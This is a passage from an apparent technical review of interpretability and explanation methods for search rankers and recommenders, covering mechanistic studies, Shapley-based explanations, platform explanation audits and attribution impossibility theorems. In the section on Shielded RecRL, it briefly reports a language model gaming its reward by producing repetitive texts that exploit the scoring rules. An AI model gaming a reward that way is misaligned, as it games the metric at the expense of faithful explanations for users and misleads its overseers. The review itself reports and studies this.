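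The same four heads stood out whether the added word was "Quebec" or "Toronto", though the exact match had a larger effect. Across all heads, the patching effects in the two test sets had a correlation of 0.99. The model therefore seems to process exact and near matches in almost the same way. That helps when a page uses a synonym, but a page about Toronto hotels is little use to someone going to Quebec.

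The model also needs to know which words are rare, and the researchers found much of this information in the embeddings. The embedding matrix has one row for each of 30,522 tokens. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits such a matrix W into a sum of simple patterns, starting with the largest:

W = σ₀u₀v₀ᵀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + …

Each u contains one number per token, and each σ gives the size of the corresponding pattern. The numbers in u₀ had a correlation of −0.71 with the tokens' IDF in the training data, so rarer tokens generally have lower numbers. u₀ accounts for about half of the variation in IDF (0.71² ≈ 0.50), so it is a rough measure of rarity.

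The researchers edited this record to check that the model uses it. For the query "computer science department number", they compared a document that just repeats "computer" with one that just repeats "science". When they changed the entry for "computer" to make the word look rarer, the first document's score rose more than the second's. Making the word look more common had the opposite effect. The trend partly reversed at some extreme settings, so editing the entry controls the scores only within limits.

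A more practical test used offensive words. The researchers collected 17,537 cases in which inserting such a word had raised a document's score, then edited the embeddings to make the word count for less. In 80% of cases, the document dropped below the version without the word. With a large edit, the model's general ranking quality fell by only 1.4%. Few other results in this field show that a finding about a ranker's internals can be used to repair it.

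The evidence on document length is weaker because the paper contradicts itself. According to the main text, the matching heads' attention falls when irrelevant sentences are added, as it would under a BM25-style length correction, but according to the appendix, attention rises while the score falls. If the appendix is right, some later part of the network makes the correction, and the researchers have not located it.

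### How well a BM25-like formula predicts the scores

Finding parts that resemble those of BM25 doesn't establish that the model combines them as BM25 does. Lu and colleagues tested this by writing the proposed computation as a formula and comparing its results with the model's real scores. For each query word q and document d, they took the word's entry in u₀ and a matching score M, which is a weighted sum of the attention that q gives to d in the thirteen matching heads. The formula is

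predicted score = sum over q of [ −a × u₀(q) + b × M(q, d) − c × u₀(q) × M(q, d) ]

The last term multiplies rarity by matches, as BM25 does. The researchers fitted the coefficients on 80% of the data, using queries of up to five tokens, and tested the formula on the rest. Its predictions correlated at 0.82 with the model's scores, compared with 0.42 for ordinary BM25 with tuned constants. Squaring these correlations shows that the formula explains about two-thirds of the variation in scores, while BM25 explains less than a fifth.

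This is good evidence that the identified parts compute much of the relevance score, but it doesn't give engineers a readable replacement for the model, because M comes from the model's own attention heads. To find out why "Toronto" counts as a partial match for "Quebec", they would still have to explain the embeddings and the heads that compare them.

The researchers repeated the test on twelve other collections, covering subjects such as finance, nutrition and COVID-19, and found a median correlation of 0.84. However, they fitted new coefficients for each query length using data from those same collections, so the result shows that the same quantities help predict scores on other subjects, but not that one fixed formula works everywhere. They also used BM25 to choose the ten candidate documents for each query, so the test would rarely have included documents that answer a query without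 sharing its words, which is where the network has most to add.

They also report that the formula achieves 88% of the cross-encoder's ranking quality, measured by a version of discounted cumulative gain. This result is less impressive given that a formula with random inputs reached about 69% and BM25 slightly outscored the cross-encoder itself. Two rankers can have similar quality while ordering documents differently, so the correlations are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

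About a third of the variation in the original test remains unexplained. Some of it may come from interactions that a linear formula can't represent, and some from heads that these test sets did not reveal. The researchers did not analyse what the MLP layers compute. They also suggest that the model may use knowledge about the world from its earlier training on general text, as Nayak suspected of DeepRank. A test that adds or removes query words is unlikely to detect this.

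The experiment also does not single out BM25, as the researchers acknowledge that other formulas based on matching terms might fit too. They chose BM25 for comparison because it is well known and earlier work pointed to it. An experiment designed around known principles can show whether a network follows them, but it may miss a method that nobody thought to test.

### Repeating the term-frequency experiment

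Earlier, in 2024, two of the same researchers and Jack Merullo reported that four attention heads in a different ranker, TAS-B, track how often a query word occurs. TAS-B has six layers with twelve heads each, and it compares separate embeddings of the query and the document. In 2025, van Marken and Petcu repeated the work in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*.

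Patching in the reproduction confirmed the main claim that a few heads carry information about term frequency, and that this information collects in the summary token in the last two layers. But the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. With this corrected, the reproduction found three important heads instead of four, and it attributed more of the effect to the added word and less to earlier occurrences of the same word. The heads' influence was positive when the word was added at the end of the document and negative when it was added at the beginning.

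Van Marken and Petcu dropped one of the original tests, which replaced every occurrence of a query word with a filler. Only about 10% of the documents contained the word, so the other 90% were identical before and after the replacement. The effect measure divides by the difference between the scores of the original and changed documents, so differences at or near zero made the results meaningless or unstable.

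They then added the same word to documents up to eleven times. For all but very common words, BM25 never lowers a score when a query word replaces a filler, because the term frequency rises and the length stays the same. TAS-B lowered the score in about 8% of pairs when the document already had one added copy, and in 39% when it had ten. TAS-B therefore lacks the monotonicity that Google's engineers build into their signals.

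A document that ends with the word "hotel" eleven times is unlike most of what the model saw in training, so the 39% may be a poor guide to normal pages. Even so, the experiment shows how much a neat account of a mechanism can depend on which inputs the researchers keep. Before analysing saturation, van Marken and Petcu excluded the pairs in which the score fell. In the remaining pairs, they found heads whose effect grew more slowly with each repetition, as a term's score does in BM25. As in the original study, they also used the 100 queries on which adding a word had changed scores the most. These choices make a mechanism easier to find but don't show how often it determines the ranking of ordinary documents.

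*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) reviews work showing that special tokens and punctuation receive much of the attention in most layers while carrying little information about relevance. High attention alone is therefore weak evidence that a word matters, so the patching results deserve more weight than the attention patterns. The paper also questions whether findings from particular models extend to other architectures, sizes and subjects.

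### Reading the vectors in a recommender

A film recommender may use no text from scripts or reviews. Matrix factorisation, a common method, represents each user and each film as a vector, a list of perhaps 20 or 100 numbers. The system scores a film for a user by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Training adjusts the vectors so that the films each user watched get high scores for that user.

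Models that use such vectors are harder to interpret than models of text. A researcher can add "Quebec" to a sentence and know what has changed, but no one can look up what the third number in a film's vector means. That number doesn't have a fixed meaning even within the system, because applying the same rotation to all the user and item vectors could change every number without changing any score.

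Researchers have tried to find readable concepts in these vectors with sparse autoencoders, a tool they borrowed from work on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector e as a new list z in which most entries are zero, then tries to rebuild the original from z:

z = ReLU(We + c)

ê = Vz + b

loss = |e − ê|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, c and b to reduce the loss, which is high if the rebuilt vector ê differs from e or if z has large entries. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Some versions instead keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero. If the method works, each entry of z, usually called a neuron, is active for one recognisable kind of item. Nobody specifies these kinds in advance, so researchers label each neuron by looking at the items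 that activate it most strongly, often with the help of a language model.

Because users and items have separate vectors, a rebuilt vector can be close to the original and still change the ranking. For a user with the vector (5, 1), film A at (1.0, 0.5) scores 5.5 and film B at (0.9, 1.2) scores 5.7, so B ranks first. If the autoencoder rebuilds A as (1.0, 0.6), A scores 5.6 and the order is unchanged. An error of the same size that rebuilds A as (1.1, 0.5) raises its score to 6.0 and moves it ahead of B.

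*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second penalty for changes in the predicted scores. Without it, the rebuilt vectors produced recommendation lists that agreed poorly with the original ones. When the penalty was too strong, more neurons became active and their meanings became less distinct. An engineer who uses this method has to give up some faithfulness or some readability.

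Their autoencoders found neurons for genres, periods and popularity in two small recommenders trained on films and music. In the matrix factorisation model for films, the 50 items that most strongly activated the "comedy" neuron were all comedies, and the top 50 for "horror" were all horror films. The share was 60% for "action" and 52% for "crime". The other film model had no general action neuron, but it had one for 1990s action films.

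These percentages cover only the items that activate a neuron most. They don't show how many comedies fail to activate the comedy neuron or what a moderate value means, and most items in a catalogue will have moderate or zero values. A label based on the top 50 films could be right for all of them and still be a poor guide to why the system showed a particular person the film ranked 900th.

One way to test a neuron's label is to change the neuron and see whether the recommendations change to match. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) did this with two recommenders, ELSA and MultVAE, which compress a person's history into a vector and predict further items from it. With ELSA, 32 active neurons per person were enough to keep about 95% of the original model's accuracy on a large film dataset. Neurons matched specific tags such as "James Bond" well and vague ones such as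 "boring" badly. For one person who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals, turning up the "love story" neuron added *Titanic* to the recommendations, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suit the person's existing tastes.

The same procedure failed with MultVAE. Its neurons were the most selective of those compared, by the researchers' measures, but many tags shared the same neuron. Boosting the neuron that best represented a tag therefore did not steer the recommendations towards that tag. Choosing neurons by a different rule helped, but the results were still worse than ELSA's. A researcher who had looked only at the labels and selectivity scores would have been misled into judging MultVAE the easier model to understand.

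Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, found a weaker effect in a larger catalogue of about 182,000 Amazon fashion products. Of their 50 neurons, 22 received only broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry". Six seemed to represent women's products. Increasing those six by half raised the share of women's products in the recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. The experiment covered 50 people with 50 recommendations each, so each change was about 25 of 2,500 recommendations.

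The researchers interpret this as a controllable gender axis. The changes went in the expected directions, and suppressing the neurons reduced categories such as lingerie. But if the six neurons contained most of what the recommender had learned about women's fashion, halving them should have had a much larger effect. The information seems more likely to be spread over many other neurons, including those with uninformative labels. An auditor who removed these six would be wrong to conclude that the system was neutral on gender.

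### From small models to deployed rankers

All these experiments used models that researchers could run and modify. No comparable tracing of a large ranker in commercial use appears to be public. Google's eDeepRank has a similar aim, but the company has not released experiments on it.

The closest work from industry changes the model's design so that there is less to trace. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) built sparse vectors into a version of ELSA that they describe as production-grade. Vančura works at Recombee, a Prague company that sells recommendation software. The sparse vectors used a tenth of the space without losing accuracy, and their active entries grouped items into segments that people could interpret. A company might adopt this design to save memory even if it cared little about interpretability. But the model only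 retrieves candidates, so other components would still determine much of the final order.

Applying the search experiments to a feed would also require a different kind of test. The Quebec experiment works because researchers know what should happen when a document gains a matching word. The equivalent for behavioural data would be to compare two viewing histories that differ by one video. But researchers have no principle like term frequency for predicting how much one more cooking video should raise a travel video's score, so they have no known formula to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) takes a more exploratory approach to models that process a person's history in order. It replaces one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the recommendations get, which tests whether the extracted features contain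 the information the recommendations depend on.

*How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to language models that judge relevance. The size of these models may be less of an obstacle if they use the same methods as smaller ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check whether two networks share a method without first working out what it is. They tested it on language models that had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Models in the Pythia family appeared to use the same method at 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so a researcher could study the small one to understand the large one. Models in the GPT-2 family solved the same task differently.

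It is reasonable to hypothesize that larger rankers in MiniLM's family share its BM25-like mechanism, but there is much less reason to expect it in rankers with a different design. Checking whether two models share the mechanism requires the internal activations of both. Researchers have those for MiniLM, but only Google could run the comparison on DeepRank.

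## Tests of the explanations given for rankings

Tracing a ranker's internal computation requires its activations, which hotel owners, journalists and most regulators don't have. They usually get a post-hoc explanation instead, which a separate method produces after the ranker has scored the items. It might be a message such as "You liked similar videos" or a bar chart that divides a page's score among its signals. Researchers test such explanations mainly for faithfulness, meaning how closely they match what the ranker computed.

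An explanation may account for one item's score, the placement of one item above another, or the order of the whole list. The correct explanation can differ among these three even for the same ranker and data.

### Dividing a score among signals

Feature attribution divides a score among the input signals. The best-known method comes from game theory and uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. In ranking, the signals are the players and the score is the payoff. The method adds the signals one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect on the score.

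Suppose page A has two signals. Text match alone would give it a score of 4, clicks alone would give 2, and both together give 10. If text match comes first, it adds 4. If it comes second, it adds 10 − 2 = 8. Its share is the average, 6. Clicks add 2 or 6, so their share is 4, and the two shares sum to the full score of 10. For m signals, the formula is

share of i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

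Here S is any set of signals that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score the ranker gives when it has only those signals. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the signals in S come before i.

Now suppose page B would score 4 from text match alone, 1 from clicks alone and 9 from both, so its shares are 6 for text match and 3 for clicks. Page A ranks higher with a score of 10, and a chart of that score would show 6 from text match and 4 from clicks. But text match contributes 6 to both pages, so A's lead of 1 comes entirely from clicks. The chart would describe A's score correctly but still mislead B's owner about why A is ahead.

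In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) produced this error with a model they had designed themselves, so they knew roughly what a good explanation should contain. The model ranks job candidates by experience, skills and grades, and multiplies a candidate's score by 0.1 if they don't meet the minimum requirements. In one test, every candidate met the requirements, so that feature could not affect their order. Shapley attribution of the individual scores still marked it as important, because failing the requirements would have cut any candidate's score by 90%.

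### Explaining a whole list

To apply Shapley's method to a list, researchers need a single number for how much the list changes when they hide some signals. RankingSHAP, Heuss and colleagues' method, uses Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of pairs of items that two lists put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical lists and −1 for reversed ones.

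The software hides a set of signals in every item at once, ranks the items again, and calculates tau between the new list and the original. It repeats this for many sets and divides tau among the signals. The software hides a signal by replacing it with values from other examples, because a ranker needs a value for every input. An engineer can also replace tau with another measure, such as how far one item moves, to explain only that item's position.

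In another test, the designed model was biased against one university and multiplied its graduates' scores by 0.7. The candidate with the best record, a graduate of that university, scored 2.27 for experience, skills and grades, but the penalty cut this to 1.59 and put the candidate third, behind candidates with 2.18 and 1.67. Of the three methods Heuss and colleagues compared, only RankingSHAP gave the university more importance for this list than for an ordinary one.

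EXS and RankLIME adapt a different technique, LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that these coefficients describe the formula, so someone also has to check how closely the formula matches the model around that input. Shapley software often relies on a similar fit because exact calculation is impractical. With 46 signals, it would mean trying about 70 trillion sets.

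Attributions also depend on the replacement values. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) describes a 2019 study of neural rankers in which different replacement values led to attributions with little correlation, even for the same query. An analyst could therefore change the explanation of a ranking by choosing other replacement values, without changing the ranker.

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, RankSHAP, divides a list's discounted cumulative gain, scaled so that the best possible order scores 1. They argue that RankingSHAP lacks the properties that make Shapley values attractive, such as shares that add up to the total, while Heuss and colleagues argue that it inherits these properties. The dispute is largely about which number to divide. Shapley's result holds for any number that one can calculate for every set of signals, so shares of tau add up to a change in tau, but not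 necessarily to a change in ranking quality.

The source of the relevance grades affects what RankSHAP explains. If the grades come from human ratings, it explains why the list is good or bad. When no ratings exist, the ranker's own scores can be used as grades, and RankSHAP then explains how the ranker arrived at its order.

### Measuring faithfulness

Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a real ranker, so Heuss and colleagues estimated reference values from 65,536 samples per explanation, far more than a practical method would use. They trained tree-based rankers on two public datasets and measured how far each explanation method misplaced the three most important signals when it sorted all signals by importance.

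| Method | Average error in places, 46 signals | Average error in places, 136 signals |
|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| RankLIME (mean) | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| Shapley values of individual scores | 2.7 | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.1 | 66.9 |

An error of 24 places would make an explanation nearly useless to an engineer looking for the main cause of a ranking. But the test favours RankingSHAP, because the reference values use the same definition of importance that RankingSHAP is designed to approximate. The results are good evidence that explaining scores is a poor substitute for explaining order, but weaker evidence that RankingSHAP captures how the ranker works. Heuss and colleagues also advise caution because they could only approximate the reference values.

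Chowdhury and colleagues used a test that needs no reference values. They tried to rebuild the ranking from the explanation alone. For 250 queries from each of two text collections, each method picked out the seven most important words and gave each a value. The researchers added up the values of the words in each document, sorted the documents by the totals, and compared the result with the ranker's order. These are the values of tau for a BERT-based ranker on web search queries:

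| Method | 10 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| RankLIME | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 |

A tau of 0.59 means the explanation puts about 80% of pairs of documents in the right order. Ten documents form 45 pairs, so it gets about nine wrong. With 100 documents, it gets about 30% of pairs wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

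RankSHAP did only slightly better on BM25, with 0.63 for ten documents and 0.47 for 100. Anyone can calculate a BM25 score exactly, so the shortfall can't be due to an opaque model. A more likely cause is the form of the explanation, which gives each of seven words a single value and so can't show the effect of how often a word occurs or how long the document is.

In a user study, thirty people also saw sets of five passages with bar charts from one of the methods and tried to put the passages in the ranker's order. Their average tau was 0.56 with RankSHAP's charts and 0.52 with RankingSHAP's. The paper reports that RankSHAP beat its strongest competitor by 19.1%, but that is its lead over RankLIME, which scored 0.47. Its lead over RankingSHAP was about 8%. People who saw random charts still scored 0.23, presumably because they could guess much of the order from the passages. A chart that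 agrees with such guesses can seem helpful even if it is wrong about the ranker.

Tests outside ranking suggest that attribution also gets harder when inputs are correlated. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared how SHAP (the standard Shapley software) and LIME ranked features with how sensitive models were to each one. The correlations were 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, where the inputs were eleven correlated chemical measurements. Search signals are often correlated too, since a useful page tends to attract both links and clicks.

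Faithfulness tests can also give conflicting scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes this to researchers agreeing that an explanation should represent a model's behaviour accurately but leaving open which claim about that behaviour it makes, so each test checks a different claim. A chart of page A's score could pass a test about that score and fail one about the page's lead, so a faithfulness score means little without a statement of which claim was tested.

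### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different result, such as adding "hotel" to the title of a hotel's page. In a recommender, the change might be to a person's history, as in "We would not have recommended this film if you had not watched these two others." PRINCE, a 2020 method cited in *Why didn't more people see it?* (2026), generates such explanations for recommenders.

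Someone who can run the ranker can check a counterfactual directly by making the change and looking at the new order. But a correct counterfactual may seem to contradict a correct attribution. Suppose page A scores 10 and page B scores 9, and text match contributes 8 points to each. If A alone lost its text match, its score would fall to 2 and B would win. Yet text match explains none of A's lead, because A would still win by 2 to 1 if both pages lost it. The two findings are consistent because the counterfactual changes only A, while the attribution compares A with B.

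A counterfactual also applies only to the change it describes. Adding "hotel" once might raise a page's rank while adding it again lowers it, as sometimes happened with the small ranker TAS-B. The benefit might also disappear if a competing hotel made the same edit.

Users may still prefer an explanation they can act on. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which did not concern ranking, reported ratings of five explanation methods. The counterfactual method DiCE scored highest for actionability and lowest for transparency, while SHAP scored highest for faithfulness and LIME lowest. These ratings are judgements of how good the explanations seemed, so they can't replace tests against a model.

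### Rankers built to be readable

A company can avoid the need for a separate explanation by using a ranker whose form people can read. The main learned example is a generalised additive model (GAM), which computes

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Training determines each function f, but each one depends on a single signal, so an engineer can plot it as a curve whose height is that signal's contribution. The engineer can explain exactly why one page ranked above another by subtracting one page's contributions from the other's. Google's top-level signals, which are weighted sums of logarithms, have a similar form.

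In return, the engineer gives up interactions between signals. Page A's text match and clicks are worth 4 and 2 separately but 10 together, whereas an additive model that gives them 4 and 2 separately must give them 6 together. This matters if, for instance, clicks are much better evidence for a page that also matches the query.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on how many such interactions the data contain. Chowdhury and colleagues cite ranking GAMs from 2020 whose curves can be reduced to a few straight segments with minimal loss of accuracy. But that loss comes from simplifying a model that is already additive. A company deciding whether to use an additive model would need to know how much less accurate it is than LambdaMART or a neural network, which this result doesn't show.

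### Explanations that platforms show to users

TikTok introduced a "Why this video" panel in December 2022, as reported in The Star's *TikTok explains how a particular video gets into your 'For You' feed* (2022). Users can open it from a video's share menu to see reasons for the recommendation.

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested these reasons with automated accounts whose every action the auditors controlled. Some accounts did nothing, while others liked videos, shared them or followed their creators, according to a summary in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025). The auditors then compared TikTok's reasons with each account's behaviour and with data about the videos. Generic reasons such as "This video is popular in your country" always appeared. TikTok gave one account that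 had never posted a comment the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos.

This is strong evidence that the messages were unfaithful, since an account with no comments can't have received a video because of its comments. The auditors didn't need access to the ranker to show this. However, the test can only catch explanations that make false claims about the account. If an account has liked cooking videos and TikTok gives that as the reason for recommending another, the claim is true, but TikTok may have recommended the video because it was popular. The 34% may therefore understate the problem for that account.

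The figure may also be out of date. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated other TikTok audits in early 2025, they found that results often held only for a short time. They also found signs that TikTok's recommender sometimes ignored likes and follows by automated accounts. Ignored likes could complicate a test of the reason "You liked similar videos", but they can't explain why TikTok would cite comments that an account never made.

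TikTok later expanded the "Why this video" feature and let users adjust their feeds by topic and keyword, according to iPhone in Canada's *TikTok's New Tools Let You Personalize Your 'For You' Feed* (2025). This does not show that the audit prompted the changes or that the reasons given by the feature became accurate. A control can be useful even when the explanations are poor, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cites earlier research in which users reported that TikTok kept recommending similar videos after they used its "Not Interested" feature.

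Advertising explanations have a different weakness. Meta has offered a "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel on Facebook since 2014, mainly to list the criteria the advertiser chose. Meta now also sells tools that use machine learning to find an audience, so an advertiser may choose hardly any criteria. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, asked 201 Facebook users to collect ads and their explanations in three rounds about a week apart, and received 3,868 ads.

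The researchers looked for ads that made sense only in one area, such as those for local events or health services. For 67% of these, the explanation gave only generic criteria, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. For another 17% it mentioned an interest, and for 16% it mentioned online activity. The generic explanations may all have been true, since an advertiser might well have chosen every adult in the country, but they left out whatever led Facebook to show a clinic's ad to someone who lived near it. Castleman and Korolova suspect that the machine-learning tools were responsible, though they couldn't see which ads had used them.

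The study also tested whether people could act on what they learned. A randomly chosen group told Facebook to show them fewer ads about either parenting or weight control, and the rest did nothing.

| Share of ads on the topic | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, asked for fewer | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, asked for fewer | 3.8% | 11.4% |
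| Weight control, did nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The control might have a modest effect that the study was too small to detect. For both topics, the people who used the control did better than those who did not. The researchers call it ineffective because neither difference was statistically significant, but that is too strong a conclusion when only 28 people used the control for the weight-control topic and each participant contributed at most 22 ads. Many participants also visited advertisers' websites at the researchers' request, which probably contributed to the increases. The evidence on explanations is firmer. Most of the 222 ads on these topics in the last round had only generic explanations, which did not indicate which setting to change.

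In 2023, Meta expanded the panel to list the user's activity that influenced an ad's delivery. Machine-learning models similar to those that help deliver the ads produce this list. That might bring the explanation closer to the real cause, but the explanation is then also a model's output and needs to be tested.

Asking users what they think of explanations would not reveal these faults. In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The participants were generally satisfied, though many doubted that platforms disclosed everything, and their knowledge of algorithms affected their ratings more than the platform or style of explanation did. An explanation such as "You commented on similar videos" is clear, and someone who comments often would have no reason to question it.

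### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write longer and more personal explanations, but some designs give them no information about how the ranker reached its decision. *Shielded RecRL* (Tiwari and Chauhan, 2026) describes a system in which a book recommender stays fixed while a language model learns to explain its choices. The recommender uses matrix factorisation, so it scores books by comparing vectors. The language model writes a short explanation from the recommended book, information about it and the person's reading history.

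During training, each text can earn up to 1 point: 0.5 for length (awarded in full at 40 words), 0.3 for relevant keywords, such as genres and authors, and 0.2 for complete sentences and correct punctuation. No part of the reward depends on why the recommender chose the book. A 40-word text that attributes a recommendation to the reader's love of dragons can earn full marks even if the recommender responded to something else in the reader's history.

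One could test such a system by changing the recommender so that it picks the same book for a different reason. A faithful explanation should change too, but here the language model would receive the same input as before, so it would have no basis for writing anything different.

Tiwari and Chauhan report that the explanations raised clicks by 22.5%, but they simulated the clicks, so the result doesn't show that real readers would respond this way. When they removed a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, the average reward rose from 0.55 to 0.70, and they found repetitive texts that exploited the scoring rules. Keeping the recommender fixed protects its accuracy, as intended, but it also means that a company could greatly improve its explanations by this measure without anyone learning more about its rankings.

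### Profiles that users can edit

In 2024, Ramos and colleagues proposed an alternative that makes readable text part of the recommender. A language model summarises a person's reviews as a short profile, and a second model uses the profile and an item's title to predict the person's rating. The person can read and correct the profile and, in principle, get different recommendations. Because the second model uses the profile to make its prediction, the profile is more likely to be a faithful explanation than a text written afterwards.

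*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) confirmed that the system predicts ratings reasonably well. Its typical error was 0.952 stars on Amazon films, against 0.925 for ordinary matrix factorisation, and 0.809 on TripAdvisor reviews, against 0.786. Errors were therefore about 3% larger with the readable profile in both cases.

Editing the profile changed predicted ratings and rankings much less than users would expect. In a test on 330 films, divided equally among romance, action and crime, the researchers changed a profile from liking romantic comedies to preferring crime and mystery thrillers. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 stars for crime films, but also by 0.059 for romances. Crime films moved up by an average of 3.9 places out of 330, and their share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%, or one film. None of the differences between genres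 was statistically significant.

The model used the profile, but mostly to estimate how generously the person rates films in general, which shifts every film's rating by the same amount and so leaves their order unchanged. When the model had both titles and descriptions, the profile alone accounted for 48.5% of the variation in predicted ratings and the film alone for 35.5%. Only 16.1% depended on the combination of the two, which would include any match between a person's tastes and a film. With titles alone, that share fell to 4.1%.

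Changing the model's internal activations directly did not help either. The researchers pushed them in the direction that distinguishes crime profiles from romance profiles. This raised the probability of a crime profile, as estimated by a simple classifier that read the activations, from 0.06 to 1.00, but the average position of crime films moved by no more than 0.2 places. Someone who relied on the classifier would have wrongly concluded that the model was now ranking films for a crime fan.

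Feature attribution was misleading here as well. The researchers measured how strongly each word in the profiles affected the predictions, then ran the same analysis on a network with random weights. The two networks shared 11 of their top 20 words. Genre words received about half as much attribution as other words, and none made the top 20.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training goal. The model learned only from films that people had chosen to watch and review, so its training data contained no bad matches between people and films. In a further test, each recommender had to pick out one film that a person had reviewed from among 99 that the person had not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the text-profile model scored 0.54 with titles and 0.51 with descriptions. A list of the most popular films, identical for everyone, scored 0.70, and a matrix factorisation model trained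 to rank scored 0.81.

Their conclusion still recommends the profiles as a way for users to steer predictions, but their experiments contradict this. The diagnosis is plausible, since matrix factorisation trained to predict ratings also scored only 0.55. However, they did not train the text-profile model to rank, so it is uncertain whether editing a profile would change what a person is shown if the model were trained that way.

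## Mathematical limits on explaining and auditing a ranker

Several theorems show what no explanation or auditing method of a certain kind can do. This is a stronger result than the failure of a single method on one ranker, where a different method might still work. The theorems cover feature attribution, the reasons companies give for single decisions, and audits of models that their owners can change. Each theorem relies on assumptions about how flexible the model is and what the auditor can see, and some real rankers and audits don't meet those assumptions.

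### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Suppose a chart attributes 2 points of a hotel's score in a travel search engine to its photos. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, the owner can't determine from such a chart whether adding photos would raise the score.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between an item's score and the average score of a set of comparison items, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each signal, a signal's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, have both properties.

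The theorem also assumes that some baseline items lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, and that the model could be any function in a rich set. The set is rich enough if it contains, for any behaviour within that range, functions that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

In an invented example, three rankers score hotels only by their number of photos. The owner's hotel has five photos. Half of the baseline hotels have one photo, and the other half have nine.

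| Number of photos | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from ranker A | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Score from ranker B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Score from ranker C | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three rankers give the owner's hotel a score of 6 and the baseline hotels an average of 4, so a complete method attributes 2 points to the photos for each ranker. But a sixth photo would raise the score under ranker A, lower it under ranker B and leave it unchanged under ranker C.

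The proof works in the same way. For any behaviour near the hotel's current value and any attribution, one can choose the function's shape further away so that the baseline average produces that attribution. Two models can therefore differ in exactly the respect the owner cares about and still have identical charts. As a result, any rule for reading the chart satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

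Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of detecting that more photos would help, across all the models in which they would. Specificity is its lowest probability of correctly reporting that they wouldn't help, across all the models in which they wouldn't. Ignoring the chart and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, while always recommending more photos gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies give a total of 1, and no rule based on the chart can guarantee a higher total.

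A guarantee has to hold even for the worst-case model in the set, and a company's actual ranker might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average cases too. For simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including credit applications and images of clothing, then changed single inputs and measured how the output responded. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the response little better than guessing. Local methods such as LIME, which examine only the model's behaviour close to the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images. None of the datasets involved ranking, but a ranker's signals resemble a table more than an image, so local methods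 may be the better choice for questions like the hotel owner's.

These limits apply to people who have only the attribution. An engineer who can run the ranker can simply try six photos. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many trials such an approach needs. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the score changes by at least ε at any point as a signal rises by up to δ, and knows that the score can't change by more than L per unit of the signal. A bump of height ε must then be about 2ε/L wide, so a trial at a random point lands on it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). The probability that n trials find it is

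1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

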